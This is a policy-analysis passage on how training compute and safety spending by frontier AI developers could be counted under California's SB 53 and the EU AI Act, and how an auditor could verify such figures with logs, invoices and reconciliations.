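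That loophole is smaller if the teacher itself used more than 10^26 operations, because the teacher would already make the company a frontier developer. The company could still argue that it owed no transparency report for the student. The invented developer benefits more from the loophole, because neither of its models passes the threshold on a narrow count. Its teacher took 5 × 10^25 FLOP and its new model took 9.5 × 10^25, excluding synthetic data.

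One practical argument against including teachers is that a teacher may train many students, and the same computation would then count towards each student's total. If the invented developer's teacher had four students, their totals would together include 20 × 10^25 FLOP for training that took 5 × 10^25. This wouldn't matter much for a rule that applies to each model separately, but adding up the declared figures wouldn't show how much computation a company had used. The teacher may also belong to another company, which may not disclose its training compute.

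Distillation within one company causes a further difficulty in Europe. Under the guidelines, everything a provider develops from a large pre-training run is part of the same model's lifecycle. But the guidelines also list distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, and they include no test for deciding whether a distilled version is a new model. If it is, the provider may leave the teacher model's training out of its total. Otherwise, the distilled version has the same legal status as its teacher.

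### Abandoned runs

The Commission and the Frontier Model Forum both leave out abandoned runs, for slightly different reasons. The Forum excludes them because the final model includes no information from them. The Commission excludes computation that improves a model only through lessons people learn, such as exploratory research that leads to a more efficient training technique.

In its draft guidelines, the AI Office proposed to leave out activities carried out before the large pre-training run, including prototypes, smaller test runs and the search for good training settings. In the final version, whether computation counts depends on how it contributed to the model, whenever it took place. If a developer stops a run halfway and uses its parameters to start the next one, the computation behind those parameters counts. An auditor would therefore have to trace where the final model's starting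 parameters came from, not just check that the developer had marked a run as abandoned.

Read literally, the principle of counting everything the developer expends would include abandoned runs. Developers would find it harder to hide computation by calling it an experiment, and the total would be closer to the computation used to develop the model. But researchers may use what they learn from a failed experiment in three later models, or in none. If they use it in three, the developer would have to assign the experiment's computation to one model, divide it among the three, or count it in full for each. That choice could be as easy to manipulate as the exclusion of abandoned runs.

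The cost of record-keeping is probably a weaker objection to counting abandoned runs. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, says in an undated paper on compute accounting that many large companies already log computation by project. Frontier developers could presumably use these logs to add up their abandoned runs, though they would still have to decide which model each run belonged to. CSET also notes that developers who report on a finished training run usually leave out the runs before it, so outsiders have little idea how much compute those earlier runs use.

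Developers produce many variants of one pre-trained model, and the Frontier Model Forum argues that assessing and reporting on each would be extremely expensive and add little information. The Forum proposes that developers report only the best variant in a fixed period, such as six months. The Commission avoids much of this repetition by treating a provider's variants as one model.

### Building on someone else's model

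Some developers release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Many companies adapt these models for their own products with a little extra training. One of the main questions Curl raises about SB 53 is whether the original training counts towards the adapted model's total.

He thinks the statute probably does count it, since it adds fine-tuning to the original training. This could cover companies that lawmakers weren't thinking of. Airbnb extensively uses Qwen, an open-weight model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. If it fine-tuned Qwen for customer service and the original training had passed 10^26 operations, Airbnb might technically become a frontier developer. Alibaba hasn't disclosed Qwen's training compute, so neither Airbnb nor a regulator could easily find out.

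Leaving out the original training would instead let companies such as Cursor, which makes programming software, release products close to the frontier while counting only their own fine-tuning. As a compromise, Curl proposes counting the whole total but limiting the term "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business. That would exempt Airbnb, but it would require a definition of "substantial".

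SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, took a simpler approach by setting a separate threshold for fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, report that an adapted version of a regulated model would have become a new regulated model only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Fine-tuning a customer-service assistant would fall far below those levels.

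In the EU, a company that modifies another company's model normally becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this will happen only in exceptional circumstances. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold. This cutoff is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP when the original model has systemic risk, and about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP when it doesn't.

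This spares most companies that adapt models, but it seems to leave a gap just below the EU's threshold. Suppose the original model took 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another company adds 2.5 × 10^24. The resulting model took 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP in total, enough for the presumption of systemic risk. But the addition is only 31% of the original, so the second company normally wouldn't become the provider, and the first company's total is still 8 × 10^24. On a plain reading, neither would have to notify the Commission. The same could happen with any original model between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. The one-third test is only indicative, so the Commission could depart from it in a particular case.

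### Whether counting penalises safety work

If safety work counts towards the total, a careful developer could reach a legal threshold sooner than a careless one. The Commission partly addresses this by excluding purely diagnostic work that doesn't change the model's parameters, including model evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The exclusion is less clear when the developer later uses the results. For example, if it trains the model on attacks that another model generated during red-teaming, those attacks could be considered synthetic data.

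Training a model to be safer changes its parameters, so it counts under both the Commission's rule and California's. Suppose the invented developer used 0.6 × 10^25 operations of its reinforcement learning to teach the model to refuse dangerous requests. Exempting this work would reduce the total with synthetic data from 10.5 × 10^25 to 9.9 × 10^25, and the model would no longer exceed California's threshold.

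That shows why developers might want the exemption and how they could abuse it. The same stage of training often makes a model both safer and more useful. Pistillo and Villalobos note that developers use fine-tuning both to align models with human preferences and to draw out their capabilities. A developer near a threshold would have good reason to label as much of this training as possible "safety work". The Frontier Model Forum has a narrower rule that an auditor could apply more easily. Under this rule, a filter that checks a chatbot's answers is a separate model if the developer never trained the two together, so the filter's computation doesn't count towards the chatbot's total.

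The penalty is also limited to developers whose totals are close to a threshold. Counting all training of the model but no testing seems the more workable rule, since an auditor can more easily check whether a job changed the parameters than why the developer ran it.

### What a correct total can still miss

Pistillo and Villalobos address a different weakness, describing ways to make a model more capable without a matching increase in the training compute that the law counts. They looked at the AI Act before the Commission published its guidelines, and at the since-rescinded Executive Order 14110.

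The first example is fine-tuning. A developer could improve a model below the threshold with a large amount of further training instead of starting a new and bigger one, and the executive order didn't make clear whether the extra training counted. SB 53 and the Commission's guidelines now both count it when the same developer does the work. Under the one-third rule, some of it may not count when another company does the work.

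Their second is the reuse of existing models, including distillation. The new rules have changed less here, because the Commission leaves out the teacher model's training and California's statute doesn't mention it. Their third is model expansion, in which a developer adds parameters to a trained model and then continues training it. The guidelines appear to cover this, because they count the computation behind any existing parameters that a new model starts from.

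The last activity is inference, the computation a model performs when people use it. Letting a model work longer on each answer can, within limits, make up for less training. None of the counting rules includes inference in the total, and the AI Office explicitly excluded such methods in its draft.

Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators account for all four techniques, partly by allowing for the training compute that a technique saves. The total would then be an estimate of how much computation a developer would have needed without the technique, rather than a count of the operations performed. They acknowledge that current estimates of the savings come from experiments that weren't designed to measure them. An auditor could confirm how many operations a developer's chips performed, but would have little basis for confirming this adjustment.

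### No common rule by late 2026

CSET contrasts computation, which has no common accounting standard, with money, energy and carbon emissions, which companies track under established standards. A US company can use several banks and still combine everything in one set of accounts because it follows Generally Accepted Accounting Principles, the country's common rules for financial statements. These rules also let investors and lenders compare companies. CSET observes that even divisions of one large company can count computation differently. It calls on standards bodies to convene the industry and write a standard for computation, naming the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the International Organization for Standardization and the engineering association IEEE.

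By late 2026, none of these bodies appears to have adopted a common rule for counting training compute. The Commission's guidelines are the most detailed from any regulator discussed here, but they are not binding and apply only to the AI Act. The Act provides for harmonised European standards, and a provider that complied with them would be legally presumed to have met the corresponding duties. If the standards are late or unsatisfactory, the Commission can adopt common specifications itself. Neither route has yet produced an agreed counting method.

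Even the Commission's own position has changed quickly. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the spring draft with the final guidelines, finds that it changed on a number of points and expects further changes. For example, the draft used mixture-of-experts models to illustrate combining several smaller models into one, though developers normally train the experts together. The final text refers instead to merging or averaging the parameters of existing models. An auditor who had learnt the rules from the draft would have had to relearn this within three months, along with the new list of exclusions.

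Curl wants US officials to settle the definitions before companies and prosecutors argue over them in court. He expects New York's attorney general to face the same questions under the RAISE Act. Curl treats California's Department of Technology as able to change the state's definition, but SB 53 only requires it to recommend changes.

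## What would a safety-spending figure mean, and can it be checked?

Safety spending has no agreed unit, and no regulator or standards body appears to have defined which work counts. If a company says it "spends 10% on safety", a reader doesn't know whether it measured money, staff or computation, what work it included, or what the 10% is a share of. Training compute is better defined, because it has a unit and the European Commission has written down much of what belongs in the total.

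### One budget, four percentages

Suppose a third hypothetical developer spends $10 billion in a year on research and development. Of this, $0.2 billion goes to alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Another $0.3 billion goes to safeguards against misuse, such as classifiers, which are smaller models that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. The developer spends $0.7 billion training its models to follow instructions. It also assigns these activities $0.1 billion of overhead, meaning general costs such as rent and office security.

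| What the developer includes | Safety spending | Share of R&D |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | $0.2 billion | 2% |
| Misuse safeguards as well | $0.5 billion | 5% |
| Training to follow instructions as well | $1.2 billion | 12% |
| Allocated overhead as well | $1.3 billion | 13% |

The accounts are identical in all four rows. The biggest jump comes from training the model to follow instructions, which makes it safer and more useful. A company with no interest in safety would do most of this training anyway, because it turns a program that continues text into an assistant people will pay for.

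Some people would also count the cost of protecting the model from theft or testing it for bias. In a 2024 article in *Science*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use, a broad category. The invented developer would miss that target even at 13%, though it might get closer by counting more of its existing work.

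The denominator matters as much. If the developer spends $25 billion a year in total, including the cost of running its models for customers, then its $0.5 billion on alignment and safeguards is 5% of research spending but 2% of all spending. A declared 2% could therefore mean this $0.5 billion as a share of all spending, or the $0.2 billion for alignment research alone as a share of research spending.

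### Money, people and computation

Safety research and capabilities research, the work of making models more capable, may need different mixes of staff and chips. Suppose the $0.2 billion for alignment research is $0.15 billion in pay and $0.05 billion in computing. If the developer spends $2 billion on pay for all its researchers and $7 billion on computing for all its research, alignment gets 7.5% of the pay but only 0.7% of the computing, so a company that wanted to look careful would publish the share of pay.

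A count of safety staff depends on how it treats people who work on safety only part of the time. Fifty engineers who each spend one day a week on safety can be counted as fifty people or as ten full-time equivalents. The *Frascati Manual*, the OECD's handbook for national statistics on research, has countries report full-time equivalents for this reason. An auditor could check such a figure against the engineers' timesheets, if they kept them.

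Any figure for safety's share of compute needs a rule for which chips count toward the total. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) separates the computing power developers use from the capacity they own, since some developers mostly rent. A developer that owned few chips and rented many could give its safety team a large share of the chips it owned but a small share of all the chips it used. The share also depends on whether it is measured in chips or in computing power. If a developer has 9,000 H100s and 1,000 older A100s, and gives its safety researchers all the A100s, they have 10% of the chips but only about 3% of the computing power.

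### What OpenAI promised in 2023

A pledge OpenAI made in July 2023 shows what happens without these rules. The company set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and committed a fifth of the compute it had secured to that work over four years.

OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing capacity it had secured by the date of the announcement, so the promised share of its total capacity would shrink as the company grew. If capacity tripled each year, that fifth would be about 7% of the total after one year and 2% after two. The wording also left the amount unclear. It could mean a fifth of the chips running for all four years, or a fifth of one year's computation spread over the four years, which is a quarter as much. It was also unclear whether "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

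In May 2024, *Fortune*, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, reported that OpenAI had never come close to providing the promised share and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, wrote when he resigned that month that the team had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI then dissolved the team. The two accounts are consistent, but OpenAI published neither the amount of compute it had secured nor the amount the team used, so nobody outside the company could calculate the share under any reading of the pledge.

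### What Anthropic declared in 2026

Anthropic has since published a measurement of how much of its AI research computing power goes to safety work. The share was about 6% in a sample week in July 2026, according to Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, and 12% for research carried out by AI itself. Anthropic called these figures conservative because it classed work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally. *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, in Business Today, reports that Anthropic also cautions that compute is an imperfect measure of investment in safety, because some of the research depends more on human expertise.

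This is far more useful than a pledge, since it has a date, a denominator and a rule for ties. But Bloomberg's report described the figure differently. Ghaffary wrote in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that 6% to 12% of the company's "computing resources" went to "safety monitoring". Monitoring is narrower than safety work, and computing resources would normally include the chips that serve customers. If research used two thirds of Anthropic's compute, 6% of research compute would be 4% of its total compute.

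One week is also a short period for work that comes in bursts. If a safety team uses 3 units of compute every week, its share is 6% when the company's research uses 50 units in total, and 3% when a large training run raises that total to 100. An auditor would want to know how the company chose the week or, preferably, to see figures for the whole year.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports the compute shares. It proposes three measures: compute allocation, how much research AI performs, and how well people oversee AI agents. The company plans to bring in independent evaluators from several organisations, give them access comparable to that of its internal risk-assessment teams, and have them monitor measures like these. To check the share as well as monitor it, the evaluators would need a classification rule detailed enough that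 they could sort the same jobs and get the same result.

A stock-market filing would carry more legal weight than a web page, because investors can sue over materially false statements in it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the US public, reached the Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) cites the filing for a total of $8.95 billion spent on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year. Taking 6% of this total gives $537 million, which would not measure Anthropic's spending on safety computing, because the 6% describes research compute in one week and Anthropic also needs computing power to run its models for customers.

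Companies may also have reasons to understate the figure. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as an attempt by Anthropic to sound like a normal company by playing down its willingness to bear real costs for safety. If that is right, a developer could prefer a broad definition of safety for the public and a narrow one for shareholders. An auditor would have to check for both overstatement and understatement.

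### How accountants draw similar lines

Companies have long had to decide what counts as research and development, a category that is similarly hard to define. International Accounting Standard 38 defines research as original, planned investigation that seeks new scientific or technical knowledge. It defines development as using such knowledge to plan or design new or substantially improved products before commercial production starts. The distinction affects profits because companies must deduct research costs at once, but must treat development costs as an asset and spread them over later years if the project meets six conditions.

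If a company can't separate a project's research phase from its development phase, the standard requires it to treat all the spending on that project as research. This is usually the less flattering classification, so being vague doesn't help the company. Anthropic's rule for ties follows the same logic.

The *Frascati Manual* counts an activity as research and development only if it is novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible. It decides borderline cases by their main objective. Work on a product counts while the aim is further technical improvement, and stops counting once the design is largely settled and the aim is to prepare for production or sales. No comparably detailed criteria exist for AI safety. A test based on the main objective would also be harder to apply to safety work. An auditor can see from engineering documents whether a design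 is settled, but a project leader may state whichever purpose helps them get chips.

A developer can also correctly report different amounts for the same safety computing, depending on which of these standards it follows. Suppose it buys chips for $1 billion and uses 20% of them for safety. The *Frascati Manual* counts capital spending in the year of purchase, which gives $200 million in the first year and nothing afterwards. Company accounts would spread the cost over the chips' useful life, which gives $40 million a year if the chips last five years.

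#### Overhead and joint costs

Overhead is the easier kind of shared cost. The invented developer's $0.1 billion includes rent, which it can divide according to the floor space each team occupies. US accounting rules include a reasonable share of indirect costs in research and development but leave out general administration that isn't clearly related to it. An auditor can check whether the developer chose a sensible basis for dividing the costs and used the same one every year.

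Joint costs are harder because one process produces two things at once. A refinery can't make petrol from crude oil without also making other fuels, so no part of the cost of the crude belongs to petrol alone. International standards accept any rational and consistent division, for example in proportion to what each product sells for. The accounting theorist Arthur Thomas argued in 1969 that such allocations are incorrigible, meaning that no evidence could prove them right or wrong.

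Training a model to follow instructions resembles the refinery, except that safety has no selling price. A developer could instead estimate what it would have spent on this training for each purpose alone. Suppose it would have spent $0.6 billion of the $0.7 billion if it cared only about a useful product, and $0.4 billion if it cared only about safety. Counting only the $0.1 billion that safety added brings alignment, safeguards and this share of the training to 6% of the research budget. Counting the full $0.4 billion brings them to 9%, and the midpoint is 7.5%. The developer's records contain only the $0.7 billion. Its managers would have to imagine the other two amounts, and an auditor could do little more than ask how they arrived at them.

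Much safety research may also make models more capable. A technique that lets people supervise a model on difficult tasks also helps the developer train it for those tasks, and research into why a model makes mistakes can show how to correct them. An auditor reviewing the year's spending may not see the benefit, since a safety discovery can lead to a better product two years later. *How to pace the US frontier*, published by AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, expects most research to be a mixture of safety and capabilities. It doubts that a regulator could separate the two, partly because the company knows much more about the work and partly because the distinction really is ambiguous.

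### Dean and Larsen's compute disclosures

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) contains the most concrete proposal for checking how developers divide their resources. It classifies compute by its effects instead of counting money. Companies would publish how they allocate their compute, and an independent auditor would verify the published allocation. Dean and Larsen want to slow AI development by moving compute away from capabilities research, and outsiders could not see whether a company was doing so without trustworthy figures.

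The company would start by keeping a workload log of all the compute it uses. Each entry would give the GPU-hours, chip type and time window, along with other details that depend on the kind of work.

| Kind of work | Whose job it was | What else the log records |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner | Code and datasets; the jobs and AI agents it started; the agent that started it |
| Serving customers | Customer's access key or login | Model; tokens; whether the results feed into training |
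| Use of models inside the company | Access key | Model; tokens; whether the results feed into training; research jobs it launched |
| Monitoring | Owner | Model; tokens; the workloads it watches |

For the last three kinds, the log would also keep transcripts, except where the company has agreed not to retain the data. The links between jobs matter because AI agents now start much of the work themselves. Without those links, an agent started under a safety project could launch a capabilities experiment that nobody traced back to it.

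The company would then convert GPU-hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and estimate how much capacity stood idle. This unit ignores utilisation, so if safety jobs ran at 20% utilisation and capabilities jobs at 40%, safety's share of GPU-hours would be about double its share of FLOP. GPU-hours are probably the better measure of how a company divides a scarce resource, but they can't be added to a training-compute total.

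#### Any benefit to capabilities

Next, AI systems and people would sort the jobs. Dean and Larsen count a job as capabilities work if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. This mainly includes training more capable models, running experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, and using models internally for any of these. The rule avoids the joint-cost problem because the company never has to divide a project, and the company gains nothing by presenting product work as safety research.

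However, the remaining share understates safety work, possibly by a lot. All of the invented developer's training to follow instructions would move to capabilities, as would any alignment research that made its models more useful. If that research were half of the alignment budget, and each project's compute were in proportion to its cost, the 2% would fall to 1%. The remaining share can also include work unrelated to safety. For example, a model that forecasts demand for the company's data centres might have no effect on capabilities, and it would raise the non-capabilities share without making anything safer.

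Anthropic's rule is more generous, because it moves a project to capabilities only if the project helps capabilities at least as much as safety. A project with a large safety benefit and a small capability benefit could therefore count as safety work in Anthropic's figures and capabilities work in Dean and Larsen's. Dean and Larsen define capabilities compute by "any" positive effect, but they describe other research as having "minimal" side effects on capabilities, and internal safety use of models as having no "significant" ones. They accept that a crisp definition is hard to give, but think the exact line matters little as long as a company can't get large capability gains from compute it hasn't counted as capabilities compute. That may be enough for someone enforcing a slowdown, but an auditor who has to sign a percentage needs to know whether "any" includes minimal effects. Whether two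 auditors would classify the same project the same way would have to be tested.

#### The example disclosure

The proposal's example company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research, 4% for other research, 4% for safeguard classifiers and 19% to serve customers, while 7% is idle. The remaining 2% serves customers but also feeds back into training, and the proposal adds it to capabilities for a headline figure of 66%.

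This company's safety share is 4% of all compute (8% if the classifiers count) or 6% of research compute, which happens to match Anthropic's figure. A second example shows the same company after it has slowed down, with 19% of compute for capabilities research, 11% for other research and 51% for serving customers. Other research has nearly tripled as a share of all compute, from 4% to 11%, but its share of research compute has risen from 6% to 37%, mostly because capabilities research shrank. A company could achieve much of that rise without giving its safety researchers more chips.

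Dean and Larsen suggest publishing such a breakdown every two weeks, along with the method, the chip conversion rates, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. The company would also describe about 30 projects it had classed as non-capabilities, chosen at random with probability proportional to their compute. Sampling these projects makes sense because a company that wants to appear to be slowing down will hide capabilities work among them.

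A sample of 30 would probably catch large misstatements. If a tenth of the non-capabilities compute were really capabilities work, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one such project. If the true share were 2%, the chance would be 45%, though that chance would increase with every new disclosure. Readers would also have to recognise a misclassified project from the company's own description. The auditor, with access to the code and the log, would be much better placed to do so.

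#### Weaknesses and the claimed 6% error

In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) says the auditor has to confirm both that the compute they can see follows the declared allocation and that the company isn't using other compute they can't see. These two tasks are much like checking declared training runs and finding undeclared ones.

Dean and Larsen say their scheme could fail if executives lied or if employees conspired without the leadership knowing. A company could also drift into gaming the measure without meaning to deceive, by using outside computing that the disclosure doesn't cover or by classifying doubtful projects in its own favour. They argue that the basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that additional measures could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. Nobody has yet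 built such a system. The evidence on whether such logs can be accurate is discussed under the question of what records an auditor needs.

It also matters whether the 6% error is a share of all compute or of the declared figure. The proposal discusses capping capabilities research at 15% of compute. If the error is six percentage points of all compute, a company that declares 12% could be at 18%, which is over the cap. If it is 6% of the declared figure, the company would be below 13%. An error of six percentage points would be too large to check a safety share, since the entire "other research" category in the example is only 4% of compute.

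To discourage false reports, Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosures in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and later move them to financial reports or a dedicated law with real penalties. They expect the prospect of liability to make chief executives and boards check the figures more carefully. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want companies to publish much more about how they automate AI research, but would limit legal mandates for public disclosure to information related to risk management. It is debatable whether a compute breakdown would qualify.

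In the version they posted on the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean say that they published quickly because they consider the situation urgent, and that they are not very confident in any given detail.

### Checking publication instead of purpose

The AI Futures Project suggested a different approach in August 2026. Under its plan, the government would require developers to spend a minimum share of their compute on safety research and to publish the results and code. The auditor would check that the developer had published the work, but would not have to decide whether it was about safety.

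The plan relies on competition to keep companies from passing off work that improves their models as safety research. A company that used its safety compute this way would pay the whole cost and then have to share the discovery with its rivals. It would do better to fund such work from the part of its budget whose results it doesn't have to publish.

AI Futures Project would start by requiring companies to spend at least around 5% of their compute on safety research, low enough that little would be lost if they used all of it for capabilities. If the arrangement produced safety research without too much progress in capabilities, the minimum could rise to perhaps 25%. Companies could also meet the minimum by donating compute to outside safety organisations. They would have to publish all results, but could withhold some code under exceptions agreed in advance, such as code that reveals a model's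 design. Researchers could ask the auditors for further exceptions case by case. The auditors would see the full records and make sure any progress in capabilities was made public.

Full publication would leak the company's production code and algorithms, which the paper acknowledges as the main drawback. To avoid this, a company might run its safety experiments on older or simpler systems, making the research less relevant to the models it sells. Allowing more exceptions would reduce that problem, but it would also weaken the deterrent and again require auditors to judge what a piece of research is for. The paper leaves open where to set the balance.

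They don't expect publication to prevent all capability gains from safety research. When they model a 25% minimum, they assume that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5% of compute directly on capabilities, which is equivalent to a fifth of the safety compute. This assumption is not based on measurements.

Requiring publication removes much of the reward for doing capabilities research under a safety label, but it doesn't ensure that the published work is any good. A company could meet its minimum with large, repetitive experiments that interest nobody, and an auditor who checks only for publication would pass them. Some safety work is also dangerous to publish. Researchers who test whether a model can help make a biological weapon, or who look for ways around its safeguards, would have to rely on the exceptions to the publication requirement.

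The same authors describe having auditors judge purpose as a competitive alternative. Auditors would verify that the compute went to safety research and estimate how much the company would gain by using any capability insights in its best models. The government would then adjust the minimum to allow for those gains. This would deal with mixed projects more directly than publication does, but auditors would have to forecast the commercial value of unfinished research, which is much harder than reading a log.

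A developer that wanted to report its spending honestly could avoid some of this by publishing separate amounts instead of one percentage. The invented developer could list its $0.2 billion, $0.3 billion, $0.7 billion and $0.1 billion and describe what each contains. An auditor could test those amounts against payroll, invoices and job records, and readers who disagree about whether instruction training is safety work could calculate their own totals.

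## What records would an auditor need, and what could the report say?

A declared total of 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP contains several claims, and an auditor would test each one separately. Financial auditors already work this way. *AS 1105*, the audit evidence standard of the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), lists the claims a company makes when it publishes accounts, such as that its recorded transactions happened and that it left none out. The standard applies to audits of company accounts, so a compute auditor would only be borrowing from it. It lets auditors use a different list if theirs covers the errors that could occur. Five claims seem to cover a training run.

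| Claim | What it means for a training run | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| The run happened | The developer trained this model on these chips | Checkpoints, training configuration, scheduler log |
| Nothing is missing | The total includes every job that the counting rule covers | Chip inventory, cloud invoices, electricity records, general ledger |
| The amounts are accurate | Hours, chip type, utilisation, parameters and tokens are right | Chip counters, invoices, training configuration |
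| The labels are right | Jobs labelled as tests or abandoned runs really were | Workload log, code, checkpoints before and after the job |
| The dates are right | The total starts and ends where the counting rule requires | Job times, invoice dates, the first checkpoint |

The scheduler is the software that assigns jobs to chips. A checkpoint is a copy of the model's parameters saved partway through training, and the training configuration is the file of settings for the run. The general ledger is the company's master record of financial transactions.

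Some of these tests are easy. The invented developer in the earlier example says it trained a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens. A checkpoint with that many parameters takes about 800 gigabytes if each is stored as a 16-bit number, so an auditor can check the parameter count from the file size. If the configuration file sets 2.5 million training steps of 16 million tokens each, the total is 40 trillion tokens, which matches the claim. A series of dated checkpoints, each a little better than the last at predicting text, is good evidence that the run happened.

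To check a job's label, the auditor can compare the model's parameters before and after the job. A job labelled as a test should leave them unchanged. The run's start date also matters. A run on 50,000 chips uses 1.2 million GPU-hours a day, so recording the start one day late would lower a 60-day total by 1.7%. If the first checkpoint came from an earlier project, some of the computation that counts may have taken place months before the official start.

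### Which records deserve more trust

The PCAOB considers evidence more reliable when it comes from a knowledgeable source outside the company, and when the auditor obtains it directly. A cloud invoice is therefore more reliable if the cloud company sends it straight to the auditor. If the developer forwards it as a spreadsheet, the auditor should find out how the developer received and processed it, then test whether anyone changed it or whether the developer's controls would have prevented changes.

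The scheduler log comes from the developer, so before relying on it, an auditor would have to test whether it is accurate and complete, or test the controls meant to keep it so. The auditor would need to find out who can edit or delete entries and whether engineers can start a job without going through the scheduler. Checking more entries wouldn't help if the developer could have rewritten all of them.

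Conversations with staff are useful but not enough on their own under the standard. A visit to the data centre only shows what was happening that day, and people may behave differently when an auditor is watching.

### Tracing 72 million GPU-hours

The invented developer rented 50,000 H100 chips for 60 days, and its cloud invoices come to 72 million GPU-hours. Suppose the jobs in its scheduler log add up to only 69.1 million. The auditor has to explain the other 2.9 million, or 4%.

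The missing hours could have many innocent explanations. The invoice covers every hour the developer reserved, including hours when chips were broken or idle, while the scheduler counts only hours assigned to jobs. A difference of two and a half days between the periods covered by the invoice and the log would also be enough to explain the gap. But the missing hours could also include training run outside the scheduler. At 40% utilisation, 2.9 million GPU-hours produce about 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding that to the declared 9.6 × 10^25 gives 1.001 × 10^26, just over California's threshold.

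The auditor might end up with a reconciliation like this one:

| Item | Million GPU-hours | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs in the scheduler log | 69.1 | Developer's log |
| Chips out of service | 1.3 | Cloud company's repair records |
| Spare chips kept ready | 0.9 | Power readings at idle level |
| Hardware tests before training | 0.4 | Test results and start date |
| Unexplained | 0.3 | None |
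| Total on invoices | 72.0 | Sent by the cloud company |

The unexplained hours are now too few to take the declared total over the threshold. Even at the chips' full peak rate, those 0.3 million GPU-hours could have produced no more than 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, which would bring the total to 9.7 × 10^25.

An auditor will find invented jobs by checking each log entry for a matching invoice, but finding omitted jobs requires starting with the invoices and looking for matching log entries. A developer just below a threshold has more reason to omit jobs than to invent them, so its auditor should put most of the effort into the second check.

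Electricity records can support the reconciliation. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, so 72 million fully busy GPU-hours would use about 50 gigawatt-hours, excluding cooling and other equipment. The 2.9 million missing hours would have used 2 gigawatt-hours if the chips were training, and much less if they were idle. Meters on individual servers would probably show the difference, though a meter for the whole building might not.

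### Why completeness is the hardest claim

The auditor can account for every hour on the invoices and still miss a second cluster that the invoices don't cover. A complete scheduler log for one cluster contains no information about another, and software that prevents anyone from altering old entries has no effect on jobs that nobody recorded.

The auditor has to start from records the developer keeps for other reasons. The general ledger should show payments to every cloud company, chip purchases, data centre rent and electricity bills. Insurance schedules and tax records may list equipment. The auditor can use these records to list every chip the developer owned or rented, calculate how many hours the chips could have run, and ask what each cluster was doing. The auditor needs to do the same for subsidiaries and contractors, since a contractor could run part of the training and bill it as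 consulting.

This would probably uncover a large hidden run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses a price of $2 an hour for an H100 in one of its cost estimates. At that price, a second run as large as the declared one would cost $144 million, and somebody in the finance department would have to approve it. But the invented developer is only 0.4 × 10^25 FLOP below the Californian threshold. A hidden run of that size would take 2.8 million GPU-hours at 40% utilisation and cost $5.6 million. A financial auditor could reasonably ignore a misdescribed payment of that size at a company that spends billions of dollars a year on computing. A clean opinion on the company's accounts is therefore weak evidence that a compute total close to a threshold is correct.

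Employees are another source. Baker and colleagues note that large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of people, and that finance, procurement and legal staff may know things that don't fit a false declaration, even if they have never heard of the hidden training run. The researchers consider whistleblower programmes and interviews the checks closest to ready, but don't claim to know how well these would work, since that depends on how many people have to keep the secret and how loyal they are.

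A developer can make completeness much easier to test by limiting its claim to specific clusters. If the claim is "Training on the clusters listed below used 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP", the auditor can count the chips involved, whereas "Training used 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP" would also require ruling out training on any other chips in the world. The narrower claim more accurately reflects what the auditor checked, but the regulator must still consider whether the developer also trained on unlisted clusters.

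### How large an error matters near a threshold

The declared 9.6 × 10^25 is 4% below California's threshold of 10^26. Suppose the auditor treats errors of up to 5% as immaterial, which would be strict compared with the European Commission's 30% tolerance. The auditor could then correctly call the figure accurate to within 5% if the true total were anywhere from 9.1 × 10^25 to 1.01 × 10^26, so a reader wouldn't know whether the developer had passed the threshold.

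To conclude that the run hadn't crossed 10^26 FLOP, the auditor would need to show that all possible understatements together come to less than 0.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The unexplained GPU-hours could account for a quarter of this, and an underestimate of utilisation could easily account for the rest. At exactly 40% utilisation, the 69.1 million hours in the scheduler log come to 9.84 × 10^25 FLOP, but at 40.7% they come to just over 10^26. Rounding the measured utilisation to the nearest whole percentage point could therefore put the run on the wrong side of the threshold.

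Measuring utilisation for a few hours wouldn't be enough either. Baker and colleagues cite Meta's report that the speed of its Llama 3 training varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day. An error of only 1.6% in utilisation would move the invented run across the threshold, so an auditor would want readings from the whole 60 days.

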